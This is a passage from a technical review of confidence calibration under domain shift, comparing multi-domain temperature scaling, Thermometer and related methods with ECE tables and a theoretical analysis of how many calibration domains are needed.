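Suppose a network gives the logits (2, 0) on every image, and is right on 88% of the images in one domain and 58% in another of the same size. It is right on 73% of the pooled images, so set-level calibration fits a temperature of 2, which gives a confidence of 0.73. The ECE on the pool is zero, but the confidence is 15 points too low in the first domain and 15 points too high in the second.

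The same can happen with any number of domains. Let Nₖ be the number of images in domain k and N the total. If every ECE uses the same bins, then

ECE of the pool ≤ Σₖ (Nₖ / N) × ECEₖ

The pool can have the lower value because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin.

Yu and colleagues found a large difference of this kind on ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and snow, at five levels of severity. They counted each combination of damage and severity as a domain, along with the undamaged photographs, for a total of 76. For a ResNet-50 with one temperature fitted on 31 of these domains, the ECE on new images from the same 31 was 1.09% when all the images were pooled, but averaged 5.80% when computed separately for each domain. They therefore use the per-domain average.

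### A temperature for each image

Multi-domain temperature scaling replaces the single temperature with one that depends on the image. It has three steps:

1. For each calibration domain k, fit a temperature Tₖ on the labelled images of that domain alone.
2. Take the features φ(x) of every calibration image from the layer just before the logits, and pair each image in domain k with the temperature Tₖ. Find the weights θ that minimize Σₖ Σᵢ (θ · φ(xᵢₖ) − Tₖ)².
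3. For a new image x, compute the temperature T(x) = θ · φ(x) and divide the logits by it.

For example, if a network needs a temperature of 1.2 on sharp photographs and 2.4 on very blurred ones, a slightly blurred photograph might get 1.8. The developer doesn't need to know which domain the new image comes from. Gong and colleagues' cluster regression differs mainly in that it fits temperatures on clusters, which can mix several domains. Neither the formula nor the least-squares fit keeps T(x) positive, so an image with very unusual features could get a meaningless temperature.

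### Results on unseen domains

Two of the three datasets have natural domains. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells, grouped by experimental batch. GLDv2 contains photographs of landmarks, grouped by contributor. Yu and colleagues trained their GLDv2 classifiers on 500 contributors. Of the other 323, they kept the 44 with at least 300 images, using 30 for calibration and 14 for testing.

For ImageNet-C, they used networks already trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They calibrated on the undamaged photographs and on severities 1 and 5, and tested on severities 2, 3 and 4. All three tests therefore use a disjoint design, except that the undamaged photographs in ImageNet-C come from the training domain. For a ResNet-50, the average ECE on the unseen domains, in percent, was:

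| Dataset | Calibration domains | Unseen domains | Uncalibrated | Set-level | Multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | 4 | 14 | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| GLDv2 | 30 | 14 | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |
| ImageNet-C | 31 | 45 | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |

Multi-domain temperature scaling removed 80% of the uncalibrated ECE with four calibration domains on RxRx1, but only 14% with 30 on GLDv2 and 34% with 31 on ImageNet-C. The datasets differ in so many other ways that this ranking is weak evidence about the effect of the number of domains. For example, RxRx1 started with by far the largest calibration error, so it had the most room for improvement.

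The method had the lowest average ECE for all ten combinations of dataset and network that Yu and colleagues tested. Its lead over set-level calibration ranged from 0.15 points, for a Vision Transformer on ImageNet-C, to 8.5 points for the ResNet-50 on RxRx1. It did better than set-level calibration on more than half of the unseen domains in each dataset and slightly worse on the rest. The largest gains were on domains where set-level calibration had an ECE above 8%.

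The large gain on RxRx1 seems to come from correcting an error that most of the unseen batches shared. With set-level calibration, the ECE was 13.51% on the pooled unseen batches, almost as high as the 13.78% average within batches. Pooling cancelled few errors, so the confidence was probably wrong in the same direction on nearly every batch. It was probably too low, because the network's ECE before calibration was 33.57% on the pooled calibration batches and 26.18% on the pooled unseen ones, and a temperature high enough for the first group would lower confidence too much on the second.

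On ImageNet-C, set-level calibration gave an ECE of 2.27% on the pooled unseen domains, compared with 5.70% within domains. The single temperature was too high for some domains and too low for others, which the regression is meant to correct.

Part of the ECE within each ImageNet-C domain also comes from chance, as in the tests of Leelar and Kull. Yu and colleagues used 100 bins and roughly 10,000 images per domain. At that sample size and bin count, chance alone could produce an ECE of up to about 3 percentage points, which could be much of the remaining 4.55%.

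The difference between a domain's mean confidence and its accuracy doesn't depend on bins. Yu and colleagues also report the average size of this difference, here in percentage points for the ResNet-50 on unseen domains:

| Dataset | Uncalibrated | Set-level | Multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | 26.20 | 13.66 | 4.76 |
| GLDv2 | 9.72 | 9.40 | 8.08 |
| ImageNet-C | 5.15 | 3.96 | 1.70 |

By this measure, the regression more than halved the error that set-level calibration left on ImageNet-C. On GLDv2, the network's mean confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 8 points after calibration on 30 contributors. This may be because contributors photograph different landmarks. The right temperature for one contributor may depend on which landmarks they visited, and photographs by 30 other people may be of little use in estimating it.

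Yu and colleagues report neither source-only nor oracle calibration for the unseen domains, so there is no way to compute an improvement ratio. On ImageNet-C, a comparison with a temperature fitted only on the undamaged photographs would have shown what the other 30 calibration domains added.

### More domains but a harder target

The main ImageNet-C test is fairly easy because the unseen severities, 2 to 4, lie between the calibration severities, 1 and 5. In an appendix to *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu and colleagues calibrated on the undamaged photographs and severities 1 to 4, then tested on severity 5. This raised the number of calibration domains from 31 to 61, but the correction now had to extend beyond the damage it was fitted on. The average ECE on the 15 unseen domains was:

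| Network | Uncalibrated | Set-level | Multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.45 | 7.97 | 5.89 |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 6.37 | 10.45 | 8.31 |
| BiT-M-R50 | 9.05 | 11.01 | 7.71 |
| ViT-Base | 7.02 | 7.33 | 6.16 |

Even with 61 calibration domains, set-level calibration was worse than no calibration for three of the four networks. This could happen if those networks were underconfident on milder damage. The pooled temperature would then be below 1 and would also raise confidence on severe damage, where accuracy is lower.

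Multi-domain temperature scaling beat set-level calibration for every network, but for EfficientNet-b1 it was about two points worse than no calibration. Yu and colleagues suggest that this network became unusually good at recognizing severely damaged photographs because its training included adversarial and augmented images.

For the ResNet-50, the ECE after multi-domain temperature scaling was 4.55% with 31 calibration domains and 5.89% with 61. The second target was harder, so the extra domains didn't necessarily increase the error, but the result shows that a substantial error can remain even with many domains when the target lies outside their range. Both tests were also easier than a test on a new kind of damage would be, because the calibration data included every kind of damage in the test. Yu and colleagues mention dividing ImageNet-C by kind of damage, but report results only for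 divisions by severity.

They did not vary the number of calibration domains while keeping the target fixed. On RxRx1, they repeated the test with three random choices of four calibration batches, so only the choice of domains varied. They also remark that set-level calibration works better with fewer domains, which is why they illustrated the method on 41 of the 76 ImageNet-C domains. That remark is about calibration on the domains in the pool, where one temperature has to fit fewer conditions when the pool is small. A smaller pool could just as well give worse calibration on an unseen domain.

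### What the regression has to learn

The layer before the logits of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so θ has 2,048 entries. The four RxRx1 batches provide only four distinct temperatures, however many images they contain, so the regression may be unable to determine which features matter.

Take a simplified case with two features, blur and darkness, and consider only the average image of each domain:

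| | Blur | Darkness | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration domain A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calibration domain B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unseen domain | 2 | 1 | unknown |

The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the two calibration domains perfectly. With (1, 0), the higher temperature is due to blur, and the predicted temperature for the unseen domain is 2. With (0, 1), it is due to darkness, and the prediction is 1. More images from A and B with the same averages would not show which weights are right, but a third domain with blurred, bright images would. In general, the averages of K domains can determine at most K weights.

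The regression uses individual images, so variation within domains narrows the choice further. Every image in a domain has the same target temperature, however hard it is to classify, so least squares favours features that vary little within each domain but differ between domains, such as the colour cast of a particular camera. These features identify the domain but may be unrelated to how often the network is wrong.

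The good result on RxRx1 suggests that four temperatures can sometimes be enough. If the batches differ mainly in one or two respects that also affect accuracy, such as image quality, the regression has to learn far fewer than 2,048 separate effects. The type of regression made little difference there. Yu and colleagues tried four alternatives to ordinary least squares, including kernel ridge regression and nearest neighbours, and the average ECE on unseen batches stayed between 4.99% and 5.44% for the ResNet-50.

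On PACS, however, the same kind of regression on three shared domains did slightly worse than a single pooled temperature. Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches differ in many ways at once, and three temperatures may be too few to separate these differences.

### Language tasks as calibration domains

Researchers studying language models can use many more domains, because every exam or question set can serve as one. A language model answering a multiple-choice question assigns a probability to each option, much as an image classifier does to each class, and the right temperature varies between tasks.

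Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small neural network to predict the temperature of a task that has no labelled data. The network takes the features φ(x) that the language model computes for a question and produces a temperature ψ(φ(x)). The average over the N available questions is the temperature for the whole task:

T = (1/N) Σₙ ψ(φ(xₙ))

Yu and colleagues first fit a temperature for each domain and then fit the regression. Shen and colleagues do both at once by minimizing the NLL over all calibration tasks, with a mild penalty on temperatures that are very large or close to zero.

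Thermometer averages over questions from the target task, so it needs unlabelled target data and is a domain adaptation method rather than a domain generalization method. Shen and colleagues also tried a separate temperature for each question, which needs no other target data, but the results were slightly and consistently worse.

They tested Thermometer on three collections. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and they selected 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, a much more varied collection. For both, they held out one task at a time and calibrated on the rest. MRQA has questions with free-form answers. There they asked the language model whether its own answer was correct and calibrated its confidence in "yes" or "no". The average ECE on unseen tasks, in percent, was:

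| Language model | Collection | Calibration tasks | Uncalibrated | Set-level | Thermometer | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | MMLU | 56 | 26.0 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | BIG-bench | 22 | 23.3 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | MRQA | 6 | 12.7 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | MMLU | 56 | 18.1 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | BIG-bench | 22 | 19.2 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 4.3 |

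A single pooled temperature removed between 37% and 63% of the ECE. Thermometer clearly improved on it in two of the five rows, LLaMA-2 on MMLU and FLAN-T5 on BIG-bench. For LLaMA-2 on BIG-bench and MRQA, the differences were well within the 95% confidence intervals. Predicting a temperature for each task therefore doesn't reliably beat pooling, even with 22 calibration tasks.

### Varying the number of tasks

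Shen and colleagues directly tested how the number of tasks affects calibration. For each of the 57 MMLU subjects, they trained Thermometer on 5, 10, 25 or all 56 of the other subjects. The average ECE for LLaMA-2 fell sharply between 5 and 10 subjects, then more slowly up to 56. They show this result in a graph but give no table of values.

Unlike the comparisons between image datasets, this experiment keeps the language model and the targets fixed. But Shen and colleagues don't describe holding the total number of questions constant, so the larger sets of subjects probably also contained more labelled data. They also give no corresponding curve for set-level calibration, which has only one number to fit and might need far fewer subjects. The tasks in this collection all have the same format, with four options per question, and tasks that differ more could require more domains.

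A more flexible predictor helped more here than on RxRx1. With 56 subjects, a linear version of Thermometer had an average ECE of 10.2%, slightly better than the 11.9% from a single pooled temperature, while versions with a nonlinear network reached 7.5 to 7.9%. Yu and colleagues saw little benefit from more flexible regressions, but they had only four distinct temperatures, probably too few to reveal a complicated relation between features and temperature.

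Shen and colleagues compared Thermometer with an ordinary temperature fitted on labelled questions from the target subject. Thermometer did better only when fewer than about thirty labelled questions were available. A developer who can label thirty target examples may therefore have little need for dozens of other calibration tasks.

*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) uses a few target labels in this way, for prompts that contain several solved examples of a task before the question. Its calibrator, CalibFormer, is a small transformer that checks how well the language model would have predicted each example from the ones before it. For every position in the sequence, CalibFormer receives the model's two highest probabilities and three numbers that describe how well the model did on the previous example. It uses these inputs to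 estimate the probability that the final answer is right.

Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three language models and ten tasks, then tested it on eight new tasks and four new models. Averaged over three of the new models and prompts with 5 to 15 examples, a smoothed version of ECE was 18.12% without calibration, 5.41% with all ten training tasks, and 5.83% with five. Ten tasks were significantly better than five, but five provided about 97% of the reduction. Dropping half of the tasks presumably also removed much of the training data, so the loss from having fewer tasks alone may be even smaller.

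Thermometer improved much more than CalibFormer when the number of tasks rose from five to ten. This is most likely because Thermometer has to learn from thousands of features what makes a task hard for the language model, whereas CalibFormer has access to the model's mistakes on the target task.

Another experiment by Dhar and colleagues supports this explanation. When they added embeddings (numerical representations of the input text) to the five numbers, the ECE on new tasks rose from 5.41% to 8.46%. It fell to 5.70% when they shuffled the order of the embedding's entries during training, which kept the similarity between examples in a prompt but prevented the calibrator from memorizing particular topics. With ten tasks, the calibrator had apparently learned to recognize the tasks themselves, as a regression on image features can learn to recognize a camera. The number of calibration domains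 a method needs therefore depends heavily on what information it uses.

*Pinocchio* (2026) describes a calibrator for language and vision-language models that was trained on 20 benchmarks from seven domains. Leaving some benchmarks out of training lowered its AUROC on them by only 0.002 on average. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it measures the ranking of answers rather than calibration. Halving every confidence would make the ECE much worse without changing the AUROC. The excluded benchmarks may also have resembled others that stayed in the training data, since the 20 benchmarks cover only seven domains. The small drop is weak evidence that seven domains are enough for calibration on an eighth.

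## Calibrating without further real domains

A developer with only one labelled domain can calibrate only on held-out images from that domain. Source-only calibration uses these images unchanged and often leaves the classifier overconfident on other domains. Two simple changes to the calibration data are to corrupt the held-out images or to add a few images unrelated to the task. The style and content swaps of Choi and colleagues also create artificial variety, but they take their styles from several training domains.

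### Fitting the temperature on noisy images

*Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) fits the temperature on validation images with added noise. The network makes more errors on these images, which usually raises the temperature, as a hard calibration domain does.

The procedure chooses the noise strengths by their effect on accuracy:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on the clean validation images, and take 1/C as chance accuracy for C classes.
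2. Mark ten evenly spaced accuracies from chance up to the clean accuracy.
3. For each one, search for the variance of Gaussian noise that brings the network to that accuracy when added to every pixel.
4. Pool the ten versions of the validation set, keep the original labels, and fit one temperature.

Even spacing puts the pool's average accuracy halfway between chance and the clean accuracy. The earlier two-class network gives the logits (2, 0) on every image and is right on 88% of familiar ones. Its accuracy on the pool is therefore 69%, so the fitted temperature is 2.5 and the confidence is 0.69. That confidence is right for a target where the network is 69% accurate, but it is 19 points too low on familiar images. Real networks usually become less confident as noise increases, so they need a smaller correction.

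Tomani and colleagues tested the method on other kinds of damage. They rotated, shifted, sheared and zoomed the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and applied blur, snow, fog and similar effects to ImageNet. The average ECE over all kinds and strengths, in percent, was:

| Data | Network | Uncalibrated | Source-only | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 32.3 | 15.8 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 20.2 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
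| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 20.6 | 15.1 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetv2 | 15.9 | 15.0 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet152 | 12.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet | VGG19 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet169 | 11.7 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNetB7 | 9.2 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| ImageNet | Xception | 20.5 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetv2 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 9.9 |

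Noise lowered the average ECE from 15.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10, but only from 7.5% to 6.2% on ImageNet. Tomani and colleagues write that it helped for all architectures, but with temperature scaling on ImageNet, it doubled VGG19's ECE and did not lower ResNet50's. The average NLL on ImageNet barely changed, from 2.70 to 2.69.

The CIFAR-10 test favoured the method because its image damage, much like the noise in the calibration set, increased in ten steps until the networks were guessing or the setting could go no further. The ImageNet damage was milder. Even with the damage at full strength, accuracy averaged 22%, and 57% for changes in brightness, while the noisiest calibration images reduced it to 0.1%.

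The result therefore depends on the noise strength, and a developer without target data can't check whether the strength is right. In the example above, using five noise levels instead of ten still gives a temperature of 2.5, but leaving out the two noisiest levels lowers it to 1.5. In the PACS tests of Choi and colleagues, noisy validation images helped on cartoons and sketches but hurt badly on photographs.

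The kind of damage matters too. When Tomani and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with speckle noise, blur, spatter and stronger colours for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the ECE rose from 5.3% to 10.2%. They conclude that Gaussian noise represents a generic shift better. But they don't describe matching the strength of the damage in the two calibration sets, so the replacement may have been too mild.

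Calibration on familiar images also got worse. After temperature scaling on noisy images, the ECE on clean ImageNet images was about as high as without calibration. Isotonic regression, which maps each confidence to a new value through a rising step function, avoided this problem and had a lower average ECE on damaged ImageNet images (4.9%). But its NLL was higher (3.03 against 2.69), and it lowered accuracy substantially when the validation set was small.

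The evidence from real shifts is mixed. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual backgrounds, angles and viewpoints, noise lowered the ECE of a ResNet50 for every calibration method. However, *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that AugMix, which trains classifiers on heavily altered images, did well on artificial damage but poorly on real shifts. The paper's own training method also needs no target data. It had the lowest ECE of the methods compared (2.36%) on tissue slides from unseen hospitals, but it requires changing how the classifier is trained.

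### Adding images unrelated to the task

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared calibration methods on eight tasks with real shifts, including mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides from other hospitals and wildlife photographs from other places. For DomainNet, they trained on Real and tested on the other five domains. They trained 420 classifiers: 240 from scratch, with six architectures and five training losses, and 180 from pretrained models.

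In 2024, Kim and Kwon used unrelated images in energy-based scaling, which computes a temperature for each image from the size of its logits. To find out whether its good results came from the formula or the images, Roschewitz and colleagues used the same images with simpler methods. For temperature scaling, they added photographs of textures to the calibration set, equal to about 10% of its size. They gave each texture a uniform label, with a probability of 1/C for every class, and fitted one temperature on the combined set.

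In the two-class example, the network's outputs on textures determine how far the temperature rises:

| Calibration data | Logits on textures | Temperature | Confidence on familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images only | none | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| With 10% textures | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| With 10% textures | (4, 0) | 1.5 | 0.79 |

A network that is very confident about textures gets a larger correction. The correction also tends to grow with the number of classes, because a uniform label then gives less weight to the predicted class.

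Methods that used the textures had the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, by both ECE and Brier score. For classifiers trained from scratch, they were statistically significantly better than methods without textures. The textures helped even for medical scans, which look nothing like them. The methods with textures did not differ significantly from one another, and plain temperature scaling was the most consistent. The benefit of energy-based scaling thus seems to come mostly from the extra images.

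Density-aware calibration, another method designed for new domains, adjusts the temperature for each image according to how far the image's features lie from those of known images. It improved calibration considerably on mammograms, worsened it on tissue slides when combined with some methods, and had little effect on several other tasks.

Like noise, the textures often raised the ECE on familiar images, sometimes substantially. The number of textures also affects the result, much as the strength of the noise does. Roschewitz and colleagues found that the best number varied between datasets. They chose 10% because it usually gave a good compromise between familiar and shifted data, but they relied on results from the shifted data to judge this. Using the same share for every task limits the advantage of having seen those results, but a developer with a new task can't be sure that 10% is right.

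The advice reverses for ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, because textures often made their calibration worse on both familiar and shifted images. Averaging already tends to lower confidence when the networks disagree, so adding textures may lower it too much. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network before averaging, which gave a lower ECE under shift than scaling the average. They found the best calibration overall with ensembles of pretrained models.

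### Pretrained models

Classifiers that started from models such as CLIP and DINOv2 were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. The improvement was clearest in the Brier score, which also reflects their higher accuracy. Pretraining rather than model size seemed to be responsible, since larger models trained from scratch tended to be less well calibrated. Textures still helped the pretrained classifiers, and temperature scaling with textures had the best average ECE over familiar and shifted data on six of the eight tasks.

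But pretraining doesn't make source-only calibration reliable. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that calibrating newer image models after training helped on mildly corrupted images but could make their calibration worse on severely corrupted ones, especially for EVA. The reason may again be a temperature below 1, fitted because the model is underconfident on familiar images. After calibration, the newer models still had a lower ECE than older ones, including under severe shifts.

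*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperatures for satellite image classifiers on clean images and tested them under simulated cloud. Average ECE went from 40.0% before temperature scaling to 40.3% after for models pretrained on satellite data, and from 24.1% to 25.1% for general-purpose models. Pretraining on the right kind of image therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration. Replacing the usual linear output layer with a Gaussian process, which bases its uncertainty partly on similarity to known examples, roughly halved ECE on severely damaged images. Accuracy was similar, but ECE on clean images rose.

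These results confirm Gong and colleagues' finding, made with small networks, that a temperature fitted on the training domain is often wrong for a new one. They also weaken the case for using source-only calibration as the only baseline when measuring the value of extra domains. Any images that raise the temperature might produce some of the large gain that three further domains gave on DomainNet. A test with textures would show how much of that gain depends on real domains.

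### Methods that use unlabelled target images

Some recent domain adaptation methods also need no further labelled domain, but they require unlabelled images from the target. In *PseudoCal*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023) blend pairs of target images, label the blends with the network's own predictions, and fit a temperature on them. They argue that two sets of images with similar patterns of right and wrong predictions should need similar temperatures.

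*Expectation Consistency Loss* describes another method that needs unlabelled target data. It adds an output to the network that estimates the chance that each prediction is right. For every level of confidence c, let a_train(c) and a_target(c) be the averages of this estimate in the training and target domains. The added training loss is the average of

|a_train(c) − a_target(c)|

over the confidences that occur in the target. Suppose that, among predictions with confidence 0.8, the estimated chance of being right is 0.8 in the training domains and 0.6 in the target. These predictions then contribute a difference of 0.2. Training reduces such differences by changing the network, so accuracy can change too.

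On photographed house numbers, a small network trained on handwritten digits had an ECE of 61.9%. Temperature scaling lowered it to 61.3%, *PseudoCal* to 52.4% and the expectation consistency loss to 21.5%. With target labels, it was 1.0%. The estimate of correctness comes from labelled training-domain images, so it may be wrong on the target images where the network most needs correcting. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* also found that existing adaptation methods often fail when the domains are very different. Unlabelled target images therefore don't guarantee good calibration.

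### Perturbed images, unrelated images and a second domain

A developer who can't see the target has to choose calibration data that resemble it in the relation between confidence and accuracy. The three kinds of data provide different information about this relation:

| Data | What the developer can measure | New labels needed | What the developer must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed images | Confidence and accuracy under artificial damage | None | Kind and strength of damage |
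| Unrelated images | Confidence when no class is right | None | Kind and number of images |
| Second real domain | Confidence and accuracy under one real change | Yes | The domain |

Unrelated images can't be used to measure how accurate the network is on unfamiliar pictures of the right classes. Suppose two networks behave identically on photographs and textures and give the logits (2, 0) on sketches, but one is right on 80% of sketches and the other on 55%. Calibrating on textures gives both networks the same temperature. At the example's temperature of 1.2, the first network is about 5 points too confident on sketches and the second about 30, a difference that labelled sketches would reveal.

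Developers can measure accuracy on perturbed images, but only under the kinds of damage they choose. A network that depends on fine texture may fail on noisy images but still recognize clean paintings, or it may cope with noise but fail on line drawings. With a labelled second domain, developers can measure accuracy under one real change instead of guessing from artificial ones. The calibration can still be off when the target is much easier or harder than the second domain, as probably happened when Quickdraw was used to calibrate for photographs in DomainNet.

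Roschewitz and colleagues did not test calibration on several domains, which they dismiss as impractical, or on perturbed validation images. They note that perturbed images help only if they resemble the real shift. Their DomainNet classifiers could be used to compare these approaches by fitting three temperatures for each target domain: one on photographs and textures, one on noisy photographs, and one on photographs and labelled images from one other domain. If adding textures improved calibration as much as adding the labelled images, there would be little reason to collect a second domain for calibration.

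## What theory says about the number of domains

The number of domains a developer needs depends on the goal. If the goal is to reduce the average error of a single temperature, the first few domains provide most of the benefit. A guarantee that covers the next domain with 95% probability requires 19 domains. Forcing a classifier to ignore every feature whose meaning changes between domains can require more than twice as many domains as there are such features. These numbers depend on assumptions about how the domains relate to one another, and collections such as PACS may not satisfy them.

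### Average error on a new domain

Suppose every domain has its own best temperature, and the logarithms of these temperatures are independent draws from one distribution with variance s. A calibrator takes the mean log-temperature of K calibration domains and applies it to a new domain. Its error has two sources. The mean of K draws misses the centre of the distribution with variance s/K, and the new domain's own best value lies away from the centre with variance s. The expected squared error is therefore

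s/K + s = s(1 + 1/K)

This calculation is an illustration, not a published result about real classifiers. The last column of the table assumes s = 0.16, so that a typical domain needs a temperature about 1.5 times higher or lower than the central one:

| Calibration domains | Expected squared error | Typical factor between the fitted and the best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2s | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.5s | 1.63 |
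| 3 | 1.33s | 1.59 |
| 10 | 1.1s | 1.52 |
| Unlimited | s | 1.49 |

The second domain lowers the squared error by 0.5s, while all the domains after the tenth together lower it by only 0.1s. An error of s remains however many domains are added, because one temperature can't suit domains that need different ones. If the domains are very similar, as two maps of one computer game may be, s is small and a single calibration domain may be enough.

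Pooling images gives large domains more weight, which slows the improvement. With weights wₖ that add up to 1, the term 1/K becomes the sum of the squared weights. If Quickdraw supplied 57% of a pool and two other domains supplied 21.5% each, the sum would be 0.42, equivalent to having about 2.4 equally weighted domains instead of three.

A calibrator can get below the floor by predicting the temperature from features of the data. Suppose p normally distributed features together explain half of the variance in log-temperature, and the calibrator fits an ordinary linear regression to the averages of K domains. The expected squared error is then 0.5s(1 + 1/K)(K − 2)/(K − p − 2), provided that K is larger than p + 2:

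| Calibration domains | One temperature | Regression on one feature | Regression on five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25s | 1.25s | too few domains |
| 10 | 1.10s | 0.63s | 1.47s |
| 30 | 1.03s | 0.54s | 0.63s |

With one useful feature, the regression matches a single temperature at four domains. With five such features, it is still worse than a single temperature at ten domains but much better at thirty. The real methods fit individual inputs, so these numbers don't apply to them directly, but the experiments show a similar pattern. A regression on three PACS domains did slightly worse than a pooled temperature, and Thermometer improved sharply between five and ten exam subjects.

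### A guarantee for the next domain

A hospital that adopts a classifier cares about calibration on its own patients rather than the average across hospitals. Suppose the developer fixes the classifier and its temperature, then measures the ECE on K domains that were not used to fit either. Suppose also that these domains and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next domain is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all K + 1 by ECE, so the probability that its ECE exceeds all K measured values is at most 1/(K + 1). This bound is 25% with three held-out domains, 10% with nine and 5% with 19.

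The guarantee can hold even when calibration is poor. If the worst of the 19 domains has an ECE of 15%, the developer knows only that the next domain's ECE will probably not exceed 15%. More domains allow a tighter limit at the same risk. With 39, the developer can use the second-highest ECE as the limit, so one unusually bad domain no longer sets it. The probability that the next domain exceeds this limit is at most 2/40, again 5%.

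The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 domains that could be drawn, and some of those sets contain only easy domains. A developer who wants to be 95% sure that at most 5% of all domains are worse than the worst one measured needs 59 independently drawn domains, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just below 0.05.

Conformal prediction applies the same ranking argument to individual data points. It outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, note that Dunn and colleagues proposed such sets for unseen domains in 2018, but aimed for a low average risk over domains. The average can be low even if the sets usually miss the right label in a few domains.

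The developer can avoid holding 19 domains back from fitting by choosing the temperature that minimizes the highest NLL over the K domains, instead of the NLL of the pool. A domain's NLL is a convex function of 1/T, so at most two domains determine this temperature, one that needs a higher temperature and one that needs a lower one. Among K + 1 exchangeable domains, the new one belongs to this pair with a probability of at most 2/(K + 1). If it doesn't, including it would not have changed the temperature, and its NLL is no higher than the highest among the other K. The developer can therefore use the same 39 domains both to fit the temperature and to limit the risk to 5%, though the limit applies to NLL and not to ECE.

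None of this holds unless the domains are exchangeable, and hand-picked image styles are not. Researchers chose the four domains in PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) because they differ, rather than drawing them at random from a population of styles. The next style a developer encounters depends on who uses the classifier. Picking the target domain at random makes the four exchangeable with one another, but the resulting guarantee doesn't extend to a fifth style.

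Hospitals drawn at random from a national register would come much closer, as long as the next hospital to use the classifier also comes from that register and equipment doesn't change in the meantime. Among the image experiments, the landmark photographs are closest to this case. If the 14 test contributors are as good as a random draw, the probability that a fifteenth has a higher ECE than all of them is at most 1/15, or 6.7%. This limit would apply only to contributors with at least 300 images, because the researchers removed the rest.

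### Targets that mix the calibration domains

A calibrator may also work on an unseen domain because that domain resembles the known ones. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu and colleagues analyse this for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. For classifiers, they argue informally that a calibrator that works on every calibration domain should also work on a target that is close to one or more of them, or a mixture of them.

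A short inequality shows how the number of domains enters for ECE. Let ECEₖ be the calibrated classifier's error on domain k, and let αₖ be the shares of a mixture of the K domains. Let D be the share of predictions that would have to change for this mixture to match the target in confidence and correctness. With the same bins throughout,

ECE on the target ≤ Σₖ αₖ ECEₖ + 2D

The expected calibration error (ECE) on a mixture of calibration domains is at most the weighted average of the ECEs on those domains. If the target domain differs from the mixture in a share D of predictions, its ECE can be higher than the mixture's by at most 2D. For example, if the ECE is 4% on every calibration domain and some mixture of them differs from the target in 3% of predictions, the ECE on the target is at most 4% + 2 × 3% = 10%.

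More domains can reduce D, because each one adds possible mixtures and removes none. They don't reduce the first term and may raise it, since one temperature has to fit more conditions. The developer doesn't need to know the shares αₖ, because the inequality holds for every choice of them. The images don't need to overlap either, unlike in the density-ratio bound, because the inequality depends only on confidence and correctness.

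The calibrator has to work on each domain separately. In the earlier example of two domains with accuracies of 88% and 58%, the pooled confidence of 73% is right for an equal mixture, but it is 9 percentage points too low for a target with 80% of its examples from the first domain and 20% from the second.

The inequality also explains why calibration can fail even with many domains. If predictions at a given confidence level are right 64 to 88% of the time in the calibration domains, every mixture of those domains falls in that range. A target where they are right 55% of the time lies outside it, and adding more domains between 64 and 88% does not bring the mixtures any closer to the target. Calibrating on mildly damaged images and testing on severely damaged ones creates this problem.

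### Removing spurious features

The discussion so far assumes a fixed classifier. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) studied when a classifier that is calibrated on several domains must ignore spurious features, which are features whose relation to the label depends on the domain. For example, technicians' marks on chest X-rays may correlate with disease in one hospital but not in another, whereas signs of infection indicate disease in every hospital.

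They first prove that one correction function calibrates a binary classifier on all domains if cases with the same output are equally likely to be positive in every domain. Enough data from one domain would then reveal the function for all the outputs that occur there. But suppose that, of the patients given a 90% probability of illness, 85% are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. No single correction can be right in both, however many domains are used for calibration.

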